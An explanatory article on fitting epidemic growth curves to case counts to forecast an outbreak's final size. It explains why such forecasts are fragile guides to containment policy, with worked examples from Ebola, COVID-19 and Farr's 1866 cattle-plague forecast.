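# Using epidemic growth-curve forecasts to set containment policy

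## Growth curves, final size and containment

An epidemic growth curve is a formula for the cumulative number of cases over time. Researchers fit it to the counts reported so far and extend it to estimate the level at which the total should stop rising. This level is the epidemic's final size, or saturation level, usually written K. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs little more than case totals. It descends from William Farr's 1866 forecast of the British cattle plague, and researchers applied it again in 2026 to an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Officials and researchers have used K to judge whether containment is working, and to argue both for stronger measures and for relaxing them. Containment means measures to stop an outbreak, such as isolating the sick, tracing their contacts, imposing quarantines and limiting movement.

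### Reading a table of cases

The typical user of such a forecast is an official who has a table of daily cumulative case counts and must decide whether current measures are enough. In *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections*, Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues (2026) assembled such a table from Congolese government reports on the 2026 epidemic. It shows 1,406 confirmed cases by 30 June and 2,073 by 14 July.

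Subtracting one total from the next gives the new cases in between, about 48 a day over that fortnight. The difference is only a rough count of new infections, because health ministries revise their totals and confirm some cases late. The growth rate is the number of new cases per day divided by the cumulative total so far. Its average over an interval is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two totals, divided by the number of days. For these two rows that gives 0.028, or 2.8% a day. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by the growth rate, which gives 25 days.

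The official wants to know the reproduction number R, the average number of people each case infects, because an epidemic shrinks when R is below one. R is related to the growth rate through the generation interval, the average time between an infection and the infections it causes. Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues (2014), in *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase*, used the formula R = e^(rT), where r is the early growth rate and T is the generation interval. Growth of 6% a day with a 15-day interval would give an R of about 2.5.

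That conversion works early on, when daily cases and the cumulative total grow at the same rate. Later the two rates differ, and the cumulative rate can fall even when control has not improved. Suppose the Congolese total had kept rising by exactly 48 cases a day. Each case would have led to about one more, with R near one, and the epidemic would have shown no sign of ending. Yet after about six weeks the total would have doubled, so its growth rate would have halved and its doubling time would have doubled.

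A falling growth rate does not by itself mean that total cases will level off. The total stops rising only when daily cases reach zero, and until then the rest of the predicted decline comes from the choice of formula.

### The curves

C is the cumulative number of cases, and C' is the number of daily new cases (strictly, the rate at which C is rising). Under exponential growth, new cases are a fixed share r of the total, and there is no final size K. The other common formulas reduce the growth rate to zero as C approaches K, each in a different way.

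| Curve | Equation | What happens to the growth rate | Total at the inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | C' = rC | Stays at r | None |
| Logistic | C' = rC(1 - C/K) | Falls in a straight line as C rises | K/2 |
| Gompertz | C' = bC ln(K/C) | Falls in a straight line as the logarithm of C rises | K/e, about 0.37K |
| Richards | C' = rC(1 - (C/K)^a) | Falls early or late, depending on a | K/(1 + a)^(1/a) |
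| Generalised logistic | C' = rC^p(1 - C/K) | Falls from the outset if p is below 1 | pK/(1 + p) |

The inflection point is where daily new cases peak and the cumulative curve starts to flatten. In the logistic curve, this happens when the total reaches half its final size, K, and the decline in daily cases mirrors the rise. With r at 0.2 and K at 4,000, daily new cases are 72 when the total is 400, peak at 200 when it is 2,000, and fall back to 72 when it is 3,600.

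On a Gompertz curve, daily cases peak when the cumulative total is a smaller fraction of the final size, K, than on a logistic curve, and the decline has a long tail. Molina-Cuevas (2020), in *Choosing a growth curve to model the Covid-19 outbreak*, gives that fraction as 0.3679, or 1/e, compared with one half for the logistic. An official who is sure that daily cases peaked at a cumulative total of 1,000 would therefore forecast 2,000 cases in all from a logistic curve and about 2,700 from a Gompertz. Chowell, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2024), in *GrowthPredict*, a primer for forecasting software, write the Gompertz curve as C' = rCe^(-bt), where the growth rate starts at r and decays exponentially at a rate set by b. K does not appear in this version, but it equals the starting number of cases multiplied by e^(r/b), so small changes in r or b can greatly change the forecast. Ten initial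 cases, a starting growth rate of 0.3 a day and a b of 0.05 give a final size of about 4,000. If b is 0.045 instead, so that growth fades a tenth more slowly, the final size is nearly 7,900.

In the Richards curve, the extra parameter a moves the inflection point. The curve is logistic when a is 1 and approaches a Gompertz curve as a approaches zero, with b equal to the product of r and a. The generalised logistic instead has an extra parameter, p, that controls early growth. Early growth is exponential when p is 1. When p is between 0 and 1, growth is slower than exponential from the beginning, and r is no longer a simple percentage per day. The GrowthPredict primer gives Ebola as an example where slower-than-exponential growth would be expected, because the virus spreads by close contact and each patient has a limited number of close contacts.

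### Fitting a curve, and what the error range covers

To fit a curve by least squares, a computer searches for the parameter values that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the reported count at each date. In the GrowthPredict primer, Chowell and colleagues fitted the generalised logistic this way to 32 weeks of mpox cases in the United States in 2022. They estimated p at about 0.8 to 0.9 and K at roughly 28,000 to 30,000, and all 32 weekly counts fell inside the curve's 95% prediction intervals.

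A fit to a completed epidemic can use both the rise and the fall in cases, but an official in the middle of an epidemic has only part of the curve. When total cases reach a tenth of the final size, K, the logistic formula multiplies exponential growth by 0.9. If the true K were twice as large, it would multiply by 0.95. Doubling K therefore changes the daily counts at that moment by only about 5%, which is well within the ordinary noise of outbreak reporting. As a result, a curve fitted before the inflection point can match the data very well and still barely constrain K.

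The error range for K usually comes from a bootstrap. The software adds random scatter to the best-fitting curve to make an artificial data set, refits the curve to that data, and repeats this hundreds of times (300 in the primer). The range is the middle 95% of the resulting K values. It shows how far K might have moved if the scatter in the counts had been different, assuming the chosen formula is right. It doesn't cover model uncertainty, which is the doubt about which formula is right, or anything that changes after the last recorded count.

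These ranges are often too narrow even for the uncertainty they are meant to cover. Least squares assumes that each data point has an independent error, but each cumulative total contains all the earlier ones, so an error in Monday's count is still in Friday's total. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, measured the effect by simulating epidemics with a known R, 500 at each of three noise levels, and then trying to recover it. When they fitted cumulative counts, their 99% confidence intervals contained the true R only about 25% of the time, although their estimates of R were fairly accurate on average. The smoothness of a cumulative curve hides this problem, because almost any sensible fit to it looks good.

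Fitting new cases instead of totals removes that fault, but the intervals can still be too narrow. Ma (2020), in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, simulated 400 epidemics and fitted curves to the weekly new cases. Nominal 95% intervals for the early growth rate contained the true value 43% of the time with the logistic curve and 65% with the Richards. Ma attributes this to chance in transmission, because a few extra infections early on change all later case counts, while the fitting procedure treats every deviation as measurement error. Neither experiment tested K directly, but it would be surprising if estimates of K were more reliable, because K depends on a part of the curve that has not happened yet.

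### What K absorbs

The logistic formula came to epidemiology from population biology, where K is the number of animals a habitat can support. Applied literally to an epidemic, K would be the number of cases at which the infection runs out of susceptible people. In most epidemics where officials have relied on the formula, K is far too small for that. Chowell and colleagues obtained a K of about 5,000 for Ebola in Liberia in 2014, or roughly one person in 900 in a population of 4.4 million. In the simplest transmission model, if each case infects two others and nothing else changes, about 80% of the population is infected before the epidemic ends.

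The Liberian curve was bending for reasons other than depletion of susceptible people. Chowell and colleagues list three possible causes: people learning how to avoid infection, public health measures getting under way, and quicker diagnosis followed by isolation. A fitted K reflects the combined effect of all of these, as well as changes in reporting. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) defines K as the maximum cumulative number of *reported* cases, and a reported total can bend because laboratories have reached their daily testing limit or because patients have begun to avoid clinics. Mwenebitu and colleagues declined to attribute the slowdown in the Congolese figures to treatment centres, contact tracing, depletion of susceptible people or changes in reporting, because aggregated counts cannot separate these effects.

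A forecast of the final size, K, assumes that the present slowdown will continue, which is a stronger assumption than that present conditions will continue. In their Liberian study, Chowell and colleagues give the reproduction number implied by a logistic fit as its starting value multiplied by (1 - C/K), where C is the number of cases so far. For a disease with a starting R of 2, R is 1.5 when a quarter of the eventual cases have occurred and 1 at the halfway mark. At the quarter mark, each case still infects an average of 1.5 others, so if behaviour and control measures stayed the same from then on, cases would go on multiplying until immunity built up. The total stops at K only if R keeps falling as the formula predicts, through precautions that people have not yet taken and isolation beds that may not yet exist.

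The curves also cannot represent daily cases rising again after a fall, because each has a single peak. Molina-Cuevas, writing while European governments were debating when to lift their lockdowns, warned that lifting them might introduce a new inflection in the counts, which none of these formulas can reproduce. The 2023 paper *An algebraic formula, deep learning and a novel SEIR-type model*, following a distinction by the epidemiologists Holmdahl and Buckee, concludes that a curve that fits part of a lockdown should not be expected to predict accurately once the lockdown ends.

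### Transmission models and scenario projections

The main alternative is a transmission model, which represents infection passing from person to person. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (Karami, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) makes the usual distinction: growth models describe the overall trajectory without explicit assumptions about how the disease spreads, while compartmental models, the most common kind of transmission model, divide the population into states and specify the rates at which people move between them. In the simplest version, everyone is susceptible, infectious or recovered. Infectious people pass on the disease at a rate β and recover at a rate γ, so R at the start is β/γ and the early growth rate is β - γ. With β at 0.3 a day and γ at 0.2, R is 1.5 and cases grow by about 10% a day. If isolation halves the time for which a patient can infect others, γ doubles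 to 0.4, R drops to 0.75 and the epidemic shrinks.

Growth curves can't be used for this calculation because they have no term for isolation. Transmission models can, but they have more unknowns. Ma counts three parameters for the logistic curve and four for the simplest transmission model. Realistic models have many more, some of which are nearly impossible to estimate from a few weeks of counts. Chowell and colleagues argued for the logistic curve in Liberia but called transmission models "ultimately preferable", mainly because researchers can test interventions in them. They recommended also running simple curves when observations are scarce.

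The two kinds of model tend to produce different kinds of statement. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) defines a forecast as an unconditional prediction of what will happen. A scenario projection describes what would happen if stated conditions held, usually without estimating how likely those conditions are. A recent example from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (2026). Mooring, Koval and colleagues simulated chains of infection, kept 500 simulated outbreaks that matched an assumed 50 deaths by 24 May 2026, and then varied the share of patients who enter isolation. Cases passed 20,000 within three months in 65% of the simulations with 20% of patients isolated, 17% with 50% isolated, and 1% with 70% isolated. An official can weigh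 those figures against the cost of more isolation beds.

Epidemiologists use terms such as "projection" and "scenario" in different ways. In the 2024 workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London reserves "projection" for an extrapolation in which conditions stay constant and "scenario" for one in which they change. A fitted K is hard to classify whichever usage one adopts. Researchers and newspapers present it as a forecast. Runge and colleagues point out that forecasts also depend on assumptions, but that a proper forecast includes the uncertainty about those assumptions in its error range. A bootstrap range around K does not include uncertainty about future behaviour or policy. K is better read as a scenario projection with the unstated assumption that the slowdown will continue. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, an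 evaluation of American COVID-19 projections, cites unpredictable human action as one reason forecasts reach only a few weeks ahead, and epidemics generally take longer than that to reach their final size.

### From K to policy

Officials, or researchers on their behalf, interpret these forecasts as suggesting that containment is working if K is small and stays stable as new data arrive, and that stronger measures are needed if K is large or rises with each refit. Chowell and colleagues found that the estimated final size for Sierra Leone and Guinea in 2014 kept increasing as they added observations. They took this as a sign that transmission was still high and the outbreak "far from over".

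For a given curve and number of cases so far, a larger K means that growth is slowing less, which gives officials good reason to worry. A rising K also means that the slowdown assumed in the previous fit did not happen, though how large a change should count as a warning is a separate problem. But K can also change for reasons unrelated to containment. Wider testing raises it, and fitting a different formula to the same data can raise it too.

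Using a low K to justify relaxing measures needs more care, because K already includes the effect of the measures in force and of others still to come. Relaxing the current measures would remove part of what made K low. Chowell and colleagues wrote that even if their optimistic forecast for Liberia proved correct, there were compelling reasons to keep the existing measures, since the vast majority of the population was still susceptible.

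## Why the assumed curve decides the forecast

A researcher can use a case table to find the total so far and how quickly the growth rate has been falling. To estimate the final size, K, the researcher extends that fall until the growth rate reaches zero and takes the total at that point. There are no counts yet for the period being forecast, so the extension depends on the assumed formula, and formulas that are nearly the same over the existing data can give very different estimates of K.

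### Extending a falling growth rate

Suppose the total number of cases in an epidemic was growing by 10% a day when it reached 1,000 and by 7% a day when it reached 2,000. Daily new cases would have risen from 100 to 140 over that period.

On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in a straight line as the total rises. Here it fell by 3 percentage points over 1,000 cases. At that pace, it will fall the remaining 7 points to zero after another 2,333 cases (7/3 of 1,000), so the final total, K, is about 4,330.

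On a Gompertz curve, the growth rate falls linearly with the logarithm of the total, so it loses the same amount each time the total doubles. It lost 3 points in the doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 and needs another 7/3 doublings to lose the remaining 7 points. Multiplying 2,000 by 2 to the power 7/3 gives a K of about 10,080.

A Richards curve with a = 0.5 lies between them, because its growth rate falls linearly with the square root of the total. As the total rose from 1,000 to 2,000, its square root rose by 13.1, from 31.6 to 44.7, and the growth rate fell by 3 points. For the rate to fall the remaining 7 points to zero, the square root must rise by another 30.6 to 75.3, which corresponds to a final total of about 5,670.

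A researcher who assumes exponential growth, which has no ceiling, must dismiss the drop from 10% to 7% as noise. The generalised growth curve, C' = rC^p, can match both readings exactly and also has no ceiling, because it is the generalised logistic without K. Its growth rate shrinks by the same factor with each doubling of total cases, here 0.7, so the rate would be 4.9% at 4,000 cases and 3.4% at 8,000, and would never reach zero. Daily cases would keep rising, to about 274 at a total of 8,000.

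Counts between 1,000 and 2,000 cases barely distinguish these curves, which differ clearly only later. The logistic and the Gompertz both take just over eight days to go from 1,000 to 2,000 cases. Four days after the 1,000th case, the logistic total is 1,453 and the Gompertz total is 1,444. At about that point, the logistic gives 125 new cases a day and the Gompertz 122, while chance alone would typically move a daily count of that size by about 11.

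| | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|
| Total 1 week after the 2,000th case | 2,950 | 3,050 |
| Total 2 weeks after | 3,640 | 4,170 |
| Total 4 weeks after | 4,200 | 6,230 |
| Peak in daily cases | 1 day after | 11 days after |
| Final size, K | 4,330 | 10,080 |

A researcher could therefore forecast next week's total well with either curve and still have K wrong by a factor of two. The difference shows up sooner in daily cases than in totals. After one week, daily cases are about 122 on the logistic and 158 on the Gompertz, and if the Gompertz is right, a logistic refitted then would put K at about 6,000. But an official who must decide on the day of the 2,000th case cannot wait a week for those counts. Depending on which curve the official chooses, the peak is due either the next day or in a week and a half. Researchers who fitted curves to the Congolese Ebola counts in 2026 faced the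 same kind of choice.

### An error of one percentage point

If the growth rate at 2,000 cases were 8% rather than 7%, the day's report would include 160 new cases instead of 140. A laboratory clearing a small backlog could account for the difference. The next table gives K for three possible growth rates at 2,000 cases, with the rate at 1,000 cases still at 10%.

| Growth rate at 2,000 cases | Logistic | Richards, a = 0.5 | Gompertz |
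|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3,500 | 4,140 | 5,660 |
| 7% | 4,330 | 5,670 | 10,080 |
| 8% | 6,000 | 9,430 | 32,000 |

The forecasts are this sensitive because K depends on the ratio of the remaining growth rate to the drop so far. This ratio is 7/3, or 2.33, with a reading of 7%, and 8/2, or 4, with a reading of 8%. Each unit of the ratio adds 1,000 cases to K on the logistic curve and doubles K on the Gompertz curve. As the two readings approach each other, the drop shrinks towards zero and K grows without limit on every curve. Reading the rate too high also changes K more than reading it too low. If the true rate is 7%, a reading of 6% cuts K by 44% on the Gompertz curve, while a reading of 8% more than triples it.

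Real fits use dozens of counts, which averages out some of this noise, but the error range still covers only the scatter around one curve. Molina-Cuevas fitted several curves to British COVID-19 totals up to 28 April 2020. The 95% range for K was about 169,000 to 178,000 with a logistic curve and about 235,000 to 245,000 with a three-parameter Gompertz curve. The gap between the two ranges is more than five times as wide as either range. An official who saw only one fit would have had no sign that the other gave such a different K.

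### Choosing a curve by its fit

The obvious response is to let the data choose the curve. The most familiar measure of fit, R², is almost useless for this. All of the British fits had an adjusted R² of at least 0.999. Molina-Cuevas therefore compared the curves with the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2m - 2 ln L

Here m is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed counts are under the best-fitting version of the curve. Lower scores are better, and the 2m term penalises flexibility. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces 2m with m ln n, where n is the number of observations, so it penalises flexibility more than AIC does when there are eight or more observations. A gap of 2 in AIC corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the lower-scoring curve, and a gap of 10 to about 150 to 1.

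The logistic had a far worse AIC score than the other curves in Britain, the United States and the European Union. Molina-Cuevas attributes this to the curve's symmetry, which makes it flatten too soon after the last observation. But the remaining British curves had similar scores, which convert to probabilities of 58% for the Richards curve and 29% and 14% for two versions of the Gompertz.

The American result is more troubling. The Richards curve and both Gompertz curves put K at about 1.35 million, so the choice among them hardly mattered, but confirmed American cases passed that figure in May 2020. Akaike probabilities add up to 100% across the curves being compared. All of these curves level off, so the comparison gave no weight to the possibility that the epidemic would not level off.

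AIC estimates how well a fitted curve would match a second set of counts from the same process on the same dates. BIC approximates which candidate most probably produced the counts. Neither score measures how well even a well-chosen candidate will forecast the period after the last count. If two curves agree over the data and diverge afterwards, as the logistic and Gompertz do in the example above, their likelihoods are nearly equal and the scores can hardly separate them. A much better score supports a curve's extrapolation only if the process that shaped the past counts continues unchanged.

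The penalty that AIC and BIC place on extra parameters can also mislead early in an epidemic. When the total is a tenth of K, a logistic curve is still so close to exponential growth that adding K may improve the fit by less than the penalty. Both criteria would then rank the exponential first, even if the epidemic was following a logistic curve exactly. The ranking would reverse a few weeks later, once the bend was visible in the data.

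The odds of one curve over another can be greatly exaggerated when they are calculated from cumulative data. For Britain, the calculation made the Richards curve about 4 × 10²⁹ times more probable than the logistic. It treats each day's total as independent evidence, even though each total includes the one before it. The logistic may well have been the worst choice, but about three months of case reports cannot justify that degree of certainty.

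Replacing growth curves with transmission models does not remove this problem. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review of 66 modelling publications, found that studies using the same data at about the same time reported different reproduction numbers (R). The review suggests this may be partly because models can perform equally well with different values of R, depending on their other parameters.

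### How much data K needs

Even a researcher who knew the right formula would have to wait a long time to get a usable estimate of K from the data. Karami and colleagues measured the wait by simulating epidemics from a known curve, adding noise to the daily new cases, and fitting the same formula to the first 20 days, the first 30, and so on. They simulated 500 data sets for each setting.

To compare parameters measured in different units, they introduced a practical identifiability index, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the upper end of a 95% interval to the lower end. An index of 1 means the upper end is ten times the lower. They call a parameter tightly constrained when its index is below 0.1, meaning the upper end is less than about 1.26 times the lower.

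The three growth curves are nested. The exponential has only the parameter r, generalised growth adds p, and the generalised logistic adds K to those two. The table gives the curves' 95% intervals after 20 days at the lowest noise level.

| Curve | r | p | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.127 to 0.151 (true value 0.14) | | |
| Generalised growth | 0.123 to 0.419 (0.14) | 0.60 to 1.00 (0.98) | |
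| Generalised logistic | 0.142 to 0.352 (0.16) | 0.74 to 1.00 (0.98) | 12,800 to 992,000 (20,000) |

Adding p makes the estimate of r much less certain, because a high r with a low p produces nearly the same early counts as a low r with a high p. The interval for K is too wide to use for planning, and its upper end is partly artificial because the researchers searched only values below 1,000,000. At day 20 the simulated epidemic had reached about 120 cases, less than 1% of its final size.

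The estimates of r and p became tight before the peak in daily cases. The estimate of K took much longer, and the upper end of its interval fell below ten times the lower end only with 50 to 60 days of data, close to the peak.

Narrower intervals were not always more accurate. When Karami and colleagues made the variance of the daily counts six times their mean, the 20-day interval for K ran from about 73,000 to 958,000. By their index, this interval was narrower than in the low-noise case (1.11 against 1.89), but it missed the true value of 20,000. The nominal 95% intervals for K contained the true value less than 90% of the time at every data length and noise level.

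The figures for the end of the simulated epidemic are less reliable. By day 90 the typical interval for K was less than one case wide. Chance alone would make a total of 20,000 cases vary by about 140 from one simulation to the next, so this precision is probably an artefact of the fitting procedure. The wide early intervals don't have this problem.

These simulations are a best case, because the researchers fitted the same formula that had produced the data. In the paper's real example, influenza in San Francisco in 1918, they restricted K to between 28,310 and 30,000, a range they took from the completed epidemic, so that example did not test a forecast of K.

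*Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of the Zika outbreak in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, also found that estimates of K converged once the data ran slightly past the turning point. It proposes getting a good estimate sooner by using outside knowledge to estimate the date of the turning point. Mosquitoes carry Zika, and their numbers are low from May each year, so the turning point was likely to come before May. The closer the assumed date was to the real one, the closer K came to the estimate from the full data. This method helps only when there is evidence other than case counts for the date of the turning point.

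### Why cumulative counts give false precision

Karami and colleagues fitted daily new cases, but many growth-curve forecasts fit running totals instead. When King and colleagues tested that practice on simulated epidemics, their 99% intervals usually missed the true R. They simulated the epidemics with a transmission model that included chance, then fitted a version of the same model without chance to both the weekly new cases and the running totals. According to an appendix to their 2014 preprint, *Avoidable errors in the modeling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, each simulation produced 39 weeks of data and started with 10 infections in a population the size of Guinea's. The true R was 1.4, and each case had a one in five chance of being reported. They used three levels of noise in the reports, ranging from simple counting noise to heavy scatter.

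Running totals carry each reporting error forward. They also smooth the counts, so a model fitted to them underestimates how noisy the reports are. When King and colleagues fitted actual Ebola counts from Sierra Leone, they estimated the excess scatter at 0.04 with weekly cases and 0.0011 with running totals.

Ignoring chance in transmission narrows the forecast range further, whichever counts the researcher fits, because the uncertainty then grows too slowly with time. Ma notes an exception for data that capture only a small share of infections, such as deaths from influenza in 1918, which were about 2% of cases. In such data, observation errors outweigh chance in transmission, so ignoring chance is reasonable.

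A modest difference in the range for R can greatly change the range of a forecast. For Liberia in 2014, King and colleagues obtained a 95% interval of 1.7 to 2.2 from weekly cases and 1.9 to 2.1 from running totals. If R stayed constant for six generations of infection, about three months for Ebola, the highest forecast of new infections in the final generation would be 4.7 times the lowest with the wider interval and 1.8 times the lowest with the narrower one.

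King and colleagues conclude that researchers should never fit models to cumulative data and should avoid forecasts from models that leave out chance. Taken literally, this would rule out most of the growth-curve forecasts that officials have received. The advice can also be impractical. *Changing Burial Practices Explain Temporal Trends in the 2014 Ebola Outbreak* (2017) used cumulative counts because nothing else was available until relatively late in the West African epidemic. Subtracting each total from the next would not have worked, because reporting errors had made some totals fall, implying negative numbers of new cases. The paper accepts that cumulative data distort mainly the estimates of variance. That is a fair defence of its central estimates, but not of a narrow error range.

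### Growth that slows without stopping

Anyone who fits a curve with a ceiling assumes that the growth rate will reach zero. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Predictability* that no one can precisely forecast the turning point and end of an epidemic while it is still spreading.

They added confinement to the simplest transmission model. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate v, either because they have essential jobs or because they stop complying. With β again the transmission rate, and γ now covering deaths as well as recoveries, active cases grow at a rate of β - γ before the lockdown. As people enter confinement, the share still circulating falls towards v/(q + v), and the growth rate settles at:

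βv/(q + v) - γ

If this is negative, active cases peak and decline. If it is positive, the epidemic slows and then returns to exponential growth at a lower rate, until immunity builds up. The case curve bends in both situations, so an official cannot tell from the bend which one they are facing.

With the paper's estimates for Spain (β = 0.425, γ = 0.021, q = 0.062, v = 0.007), active cases in the model grow by 40% a day before the lockdown, about 21% after ten days of confinement and 7% after thirty. Growth then levels off at 2.2% a day, which still doubles active cases every month, although an official watching the earlier decline might reasonably expect growth to reach zero within weeks. Logistic and Gompertz curves cannot represent this outcome, because in both of them growth that slows eventually stops. Castro and colleagues add that such curves cannot reproduce plateaus like those that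 lasted for months in Spain and Italy.

They fitted the model to Spain's official counts up to 29 March 2020 and dated the start of confinement to 11 March, when schools closed. They used a Bayesian method, which samples combinations of parameter values more often the better they agree with the data and with prior assumptions. Confinement eventually made active cases peak in only 26% of the combinations and merely slowed their growth in the rest. The 95% range for future cases included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth.

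Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, and active cases peaked around 18 April. The 26% figure applied to the measures in force before the closure, so the peak neither confirms nor refutes it. The figure also comes from a single model, so it leaves out model uncertainty, as a bootstrap range does. The model has no delay between infection and diagnosis. Many people whose cases were reported in late March would have caught the virus before the lockdown, so the fit may have made the measures look weaker than they were. The wide range of outcomes is more convincing than the exact percentage. Castro and colleagues concluded that a slowdown does not justify delaying stronger measures.

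Better data would not have solved the problem. The researchers also generated noise-free data from the model itself, using the Spanish estimates, under which confinement fails to stop the growth. They then fitted the model to the growing phase, still allowing for noise of unknown size, as they would have to with real reports. The possible futures still varied widely, and 3% of them had the epidemic under control. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

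Chance in transmission makes forecasts uncertain even when the parameter values are exact. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* examined outbreaks that are already under control, with R below one and every parameter known. If such an outbreak starts from a single case, the standard deviation of its final size is larger than the average unless R is below about 0.41, which means patients stop being infectious at more than about 2.41 times the rate at which they infect others. With 100 independent chains of infection, the standard deviation relative to the average is a tenth as large, so chance in transmission matters most in small outbreaks.

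Even after an epidemic has peaked, its end date remains uncertain. When Castro and colleagues refitted their model with data up to 9 May, three weeks after the Spanish peak, the estimated date on which active cases would first fall below 1,000 still ranged over about three months, centred on the end of October.

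## Farr's law: cattle plague in 1866 and AIDS in 1990

The physician William Farr (1807–1883) spent almost 40 years at Britain's General Register Office, turning death records into statistics. His 1866 letter on the cattle plague was probably the first mathematical forecast of an epidemic, according to the 2024 paper *John Cross, epidemic theory, and mathematically modeling the Norwich smallpox epidemic*. Farr avoided the errors that build up in cumulative counts by working with new cases, but he still had to assume how the slowdown in growth would continue.

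### Ratios of ratios

The forecaster divides each period's new cases by the previous period's, which gives a ratio above one while cases are rising. Dividing each ratio by the one before it gives a second ratio, which is below one if growth is slowing. The forecaster assumes that this second ratio will stay constant and uses it to project future cases.

The weekly cattle-plague returns show how this works. On 6 January 1866 The Spectator, a London weekly, reported 7,700 newly attacked cattle, up from 6,200 the week before. A week later it gave the 7,700 figure as 7,693 and reported 9,120 new cases. The weekly growth ratios are 7,693/6,200 = 1.241 and 9,120/7,693 = 1.185, and the ratio of the second to the first is 1.185/1.241 = 0.955. The next growth ratio should therefore be 1.185 × 0.955 = 1.133, which gives about 10,330 cases for the following week. The table extends this forecast and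 compares it with later returns.

| Week ending | Ratio to previous week, extended | Cases, extended | Cases reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 1866 | 1.034 | 11,560 | 11,745 |
| 3 February | 0.988 | 11,420 | 11,457 |
| 17 February | 0.902 | 9,720 | 13,001 |
| 24 February | 0.862 | 8,370 | 10,167 |
| 31 March | 0.686 | 2,000 | 3,956 |

A forecast from three early counts matched the levels of late January and early February very closely but put the peak three weeks too early. The forecast is also sensitive to small changes in the counts. Raising the first count from 6,200 to 6,300 would have moved the forecast peak two weeks later and increased the forecast total from about 136,000 cases to about 200,000. Farr compared four-week periods, which smooths out some of this noise.

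In symbols, if the first count is I₀, the first ratio is g and the second ratio is s, the count n periods later is:

I₀ × gⁿ × s^(n(n-1)/2)

The logarithm of this expression contains a term in n² that is negative when s is below one, so the series follows a bell-shaped normal curve, as the epidemiologist John Brownlee worked out after Farr's death. The cumulative total is a symmetric S-curve, like the logistic. But late in a logistic epidemic, new cases fall by a nearly constant percentage each week, whereas on Farr's curve the percentage fall keeps growing. Any second ratio below one, however close to it, guarantees that the epidemic will peak and die out.

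### What would keep the second ratio constant

Farr promised to explain his derivation but never did. Santillana, Tuite and colleagues (2016), in *Relatedness of the Incidence Decay with Exponential Adjustment (IDEA) Model, "Farr's Law"*, connected the rule to the reproduction number. If each period is one generation of infection, the first ratio is R. A constant second ratio means R falls by the same proportion in every generation. With R at 2 and a second ratio of 0.8, R takes the values 2, 1.6, 1.28, 1.02 and 0.82, so cases start to fall in the fifth generation. Santillana and colleagues showed that a simple transmission model produces almost the same curve if control improves at this rate and the epidemic infects only a small part of the population.

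Farr gave three reasons for the slowdown. Recovered animals could not catch the disease again, deaths thinned the herds, and he believed the infectious matter lost strength each time it passed to a new body. The first two are compatible with modern epidemiology, but the third is not. None explains why the decline should be so regular.

Santillana and colleagues leave the cause of the slowdown open, suggesting it could be public health measures, changes in behaviour or unnoticed infections that leave people immune. They also conclude that the course of an epidemic depends more on control and behaviour than on the disease itself, because the second ratio doesn't depend on the initial R. That conclusion goes too far, because the initial R cancels out when one ratio is divided by another, whatever is causing the slowdown.

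Their own data give little support for a constant ratio. The ratio varied substantially from one interval to the next in both the West African Ebola epidemic and the chikungunya epidemic in the Americas. The chikungunya ratio rose far above one in October 2014, when a new wave apparently began. Farr's rule cannot predict such a jump, although a sudden rise in the ratio might serve as a warning.

### The alarm of February 1866

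The cattle plague, or rinderpest, reached London in June 1865. The Medical Officer of Health for Hackney dated the earliest known case to 24 June, in Lambeth. Parliament hurried to legislate the following February. The government introduced its Cattle Diseases Bill on 12 February, and the Commons debated its second reading two days later. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the Northamptonshire MP Hunt thought the bill a bad one but would not risk delaying it by even a day. Hansard's *Lords Sitting of 19 February 1866* shows that the Lords took all the bill's remaining stages that day.

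The bill required local authorities to slaughter diseased cattle, allowed them to slaughter animals that had been in contact with the sick, and compensated the owners. The MP Robert Lowe argued that farmers would otherwise hide the disease and sell infected stock. The Spectator's *News of the Week* reported that ministers wanted to let cattle keep travelling by rail, but that Hunt carried an amendment banning all movement, with exceptions to be settled later.

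John Bright, the MP for Birmingham, opposed the slaughter. He supported strict isolation on farms but argued that such plagues "run their course" and that no legislation could stop one already present in 1,500 parishes or townships.

An MP had asserted that cases of cattle plague would go on multiplying. Farr replied in a letter, using numerical evidence, that cases were still rising but the rate of increase was falling, and that the epidemic would be large but would end within months. Cases peaked at 13,001 in the week to 17 February and had fallen to 3,956 a week by the end of March.

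### Whether the measures made the forecast look right

Farr was right that cases would soon fall, but it is much harder to say whether they would have fallen without the new law. In April, The Spectator argued that they would have, pointing out that cases had dropped to 10,167 in the week to 24 February, before any of the legislation came into operation. That was a 22% fall from the week before. Over the next five weeks, as the law took effect, cases fell by an average of about 17% a week, so the national returns show no acceleration that could be credited to the Act.

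But controls had begun well before the Act. Government decrees called Orders in Council had already given the counties sweeping powers over cattle movements. According to the Spectator, the Lincolnshire authorities could treat moving a bullock as an offence, and the local gentry, who at first resented the rules, enforced them actively once the disease became dangerous. Hunt told the Commons that inspectors could already order the slaughter of sick animals. Containment may therefore have caused part of the drop in late February. The Act may also have contributed to the steady fall in March, since without it the decline might have slowed or stopped.

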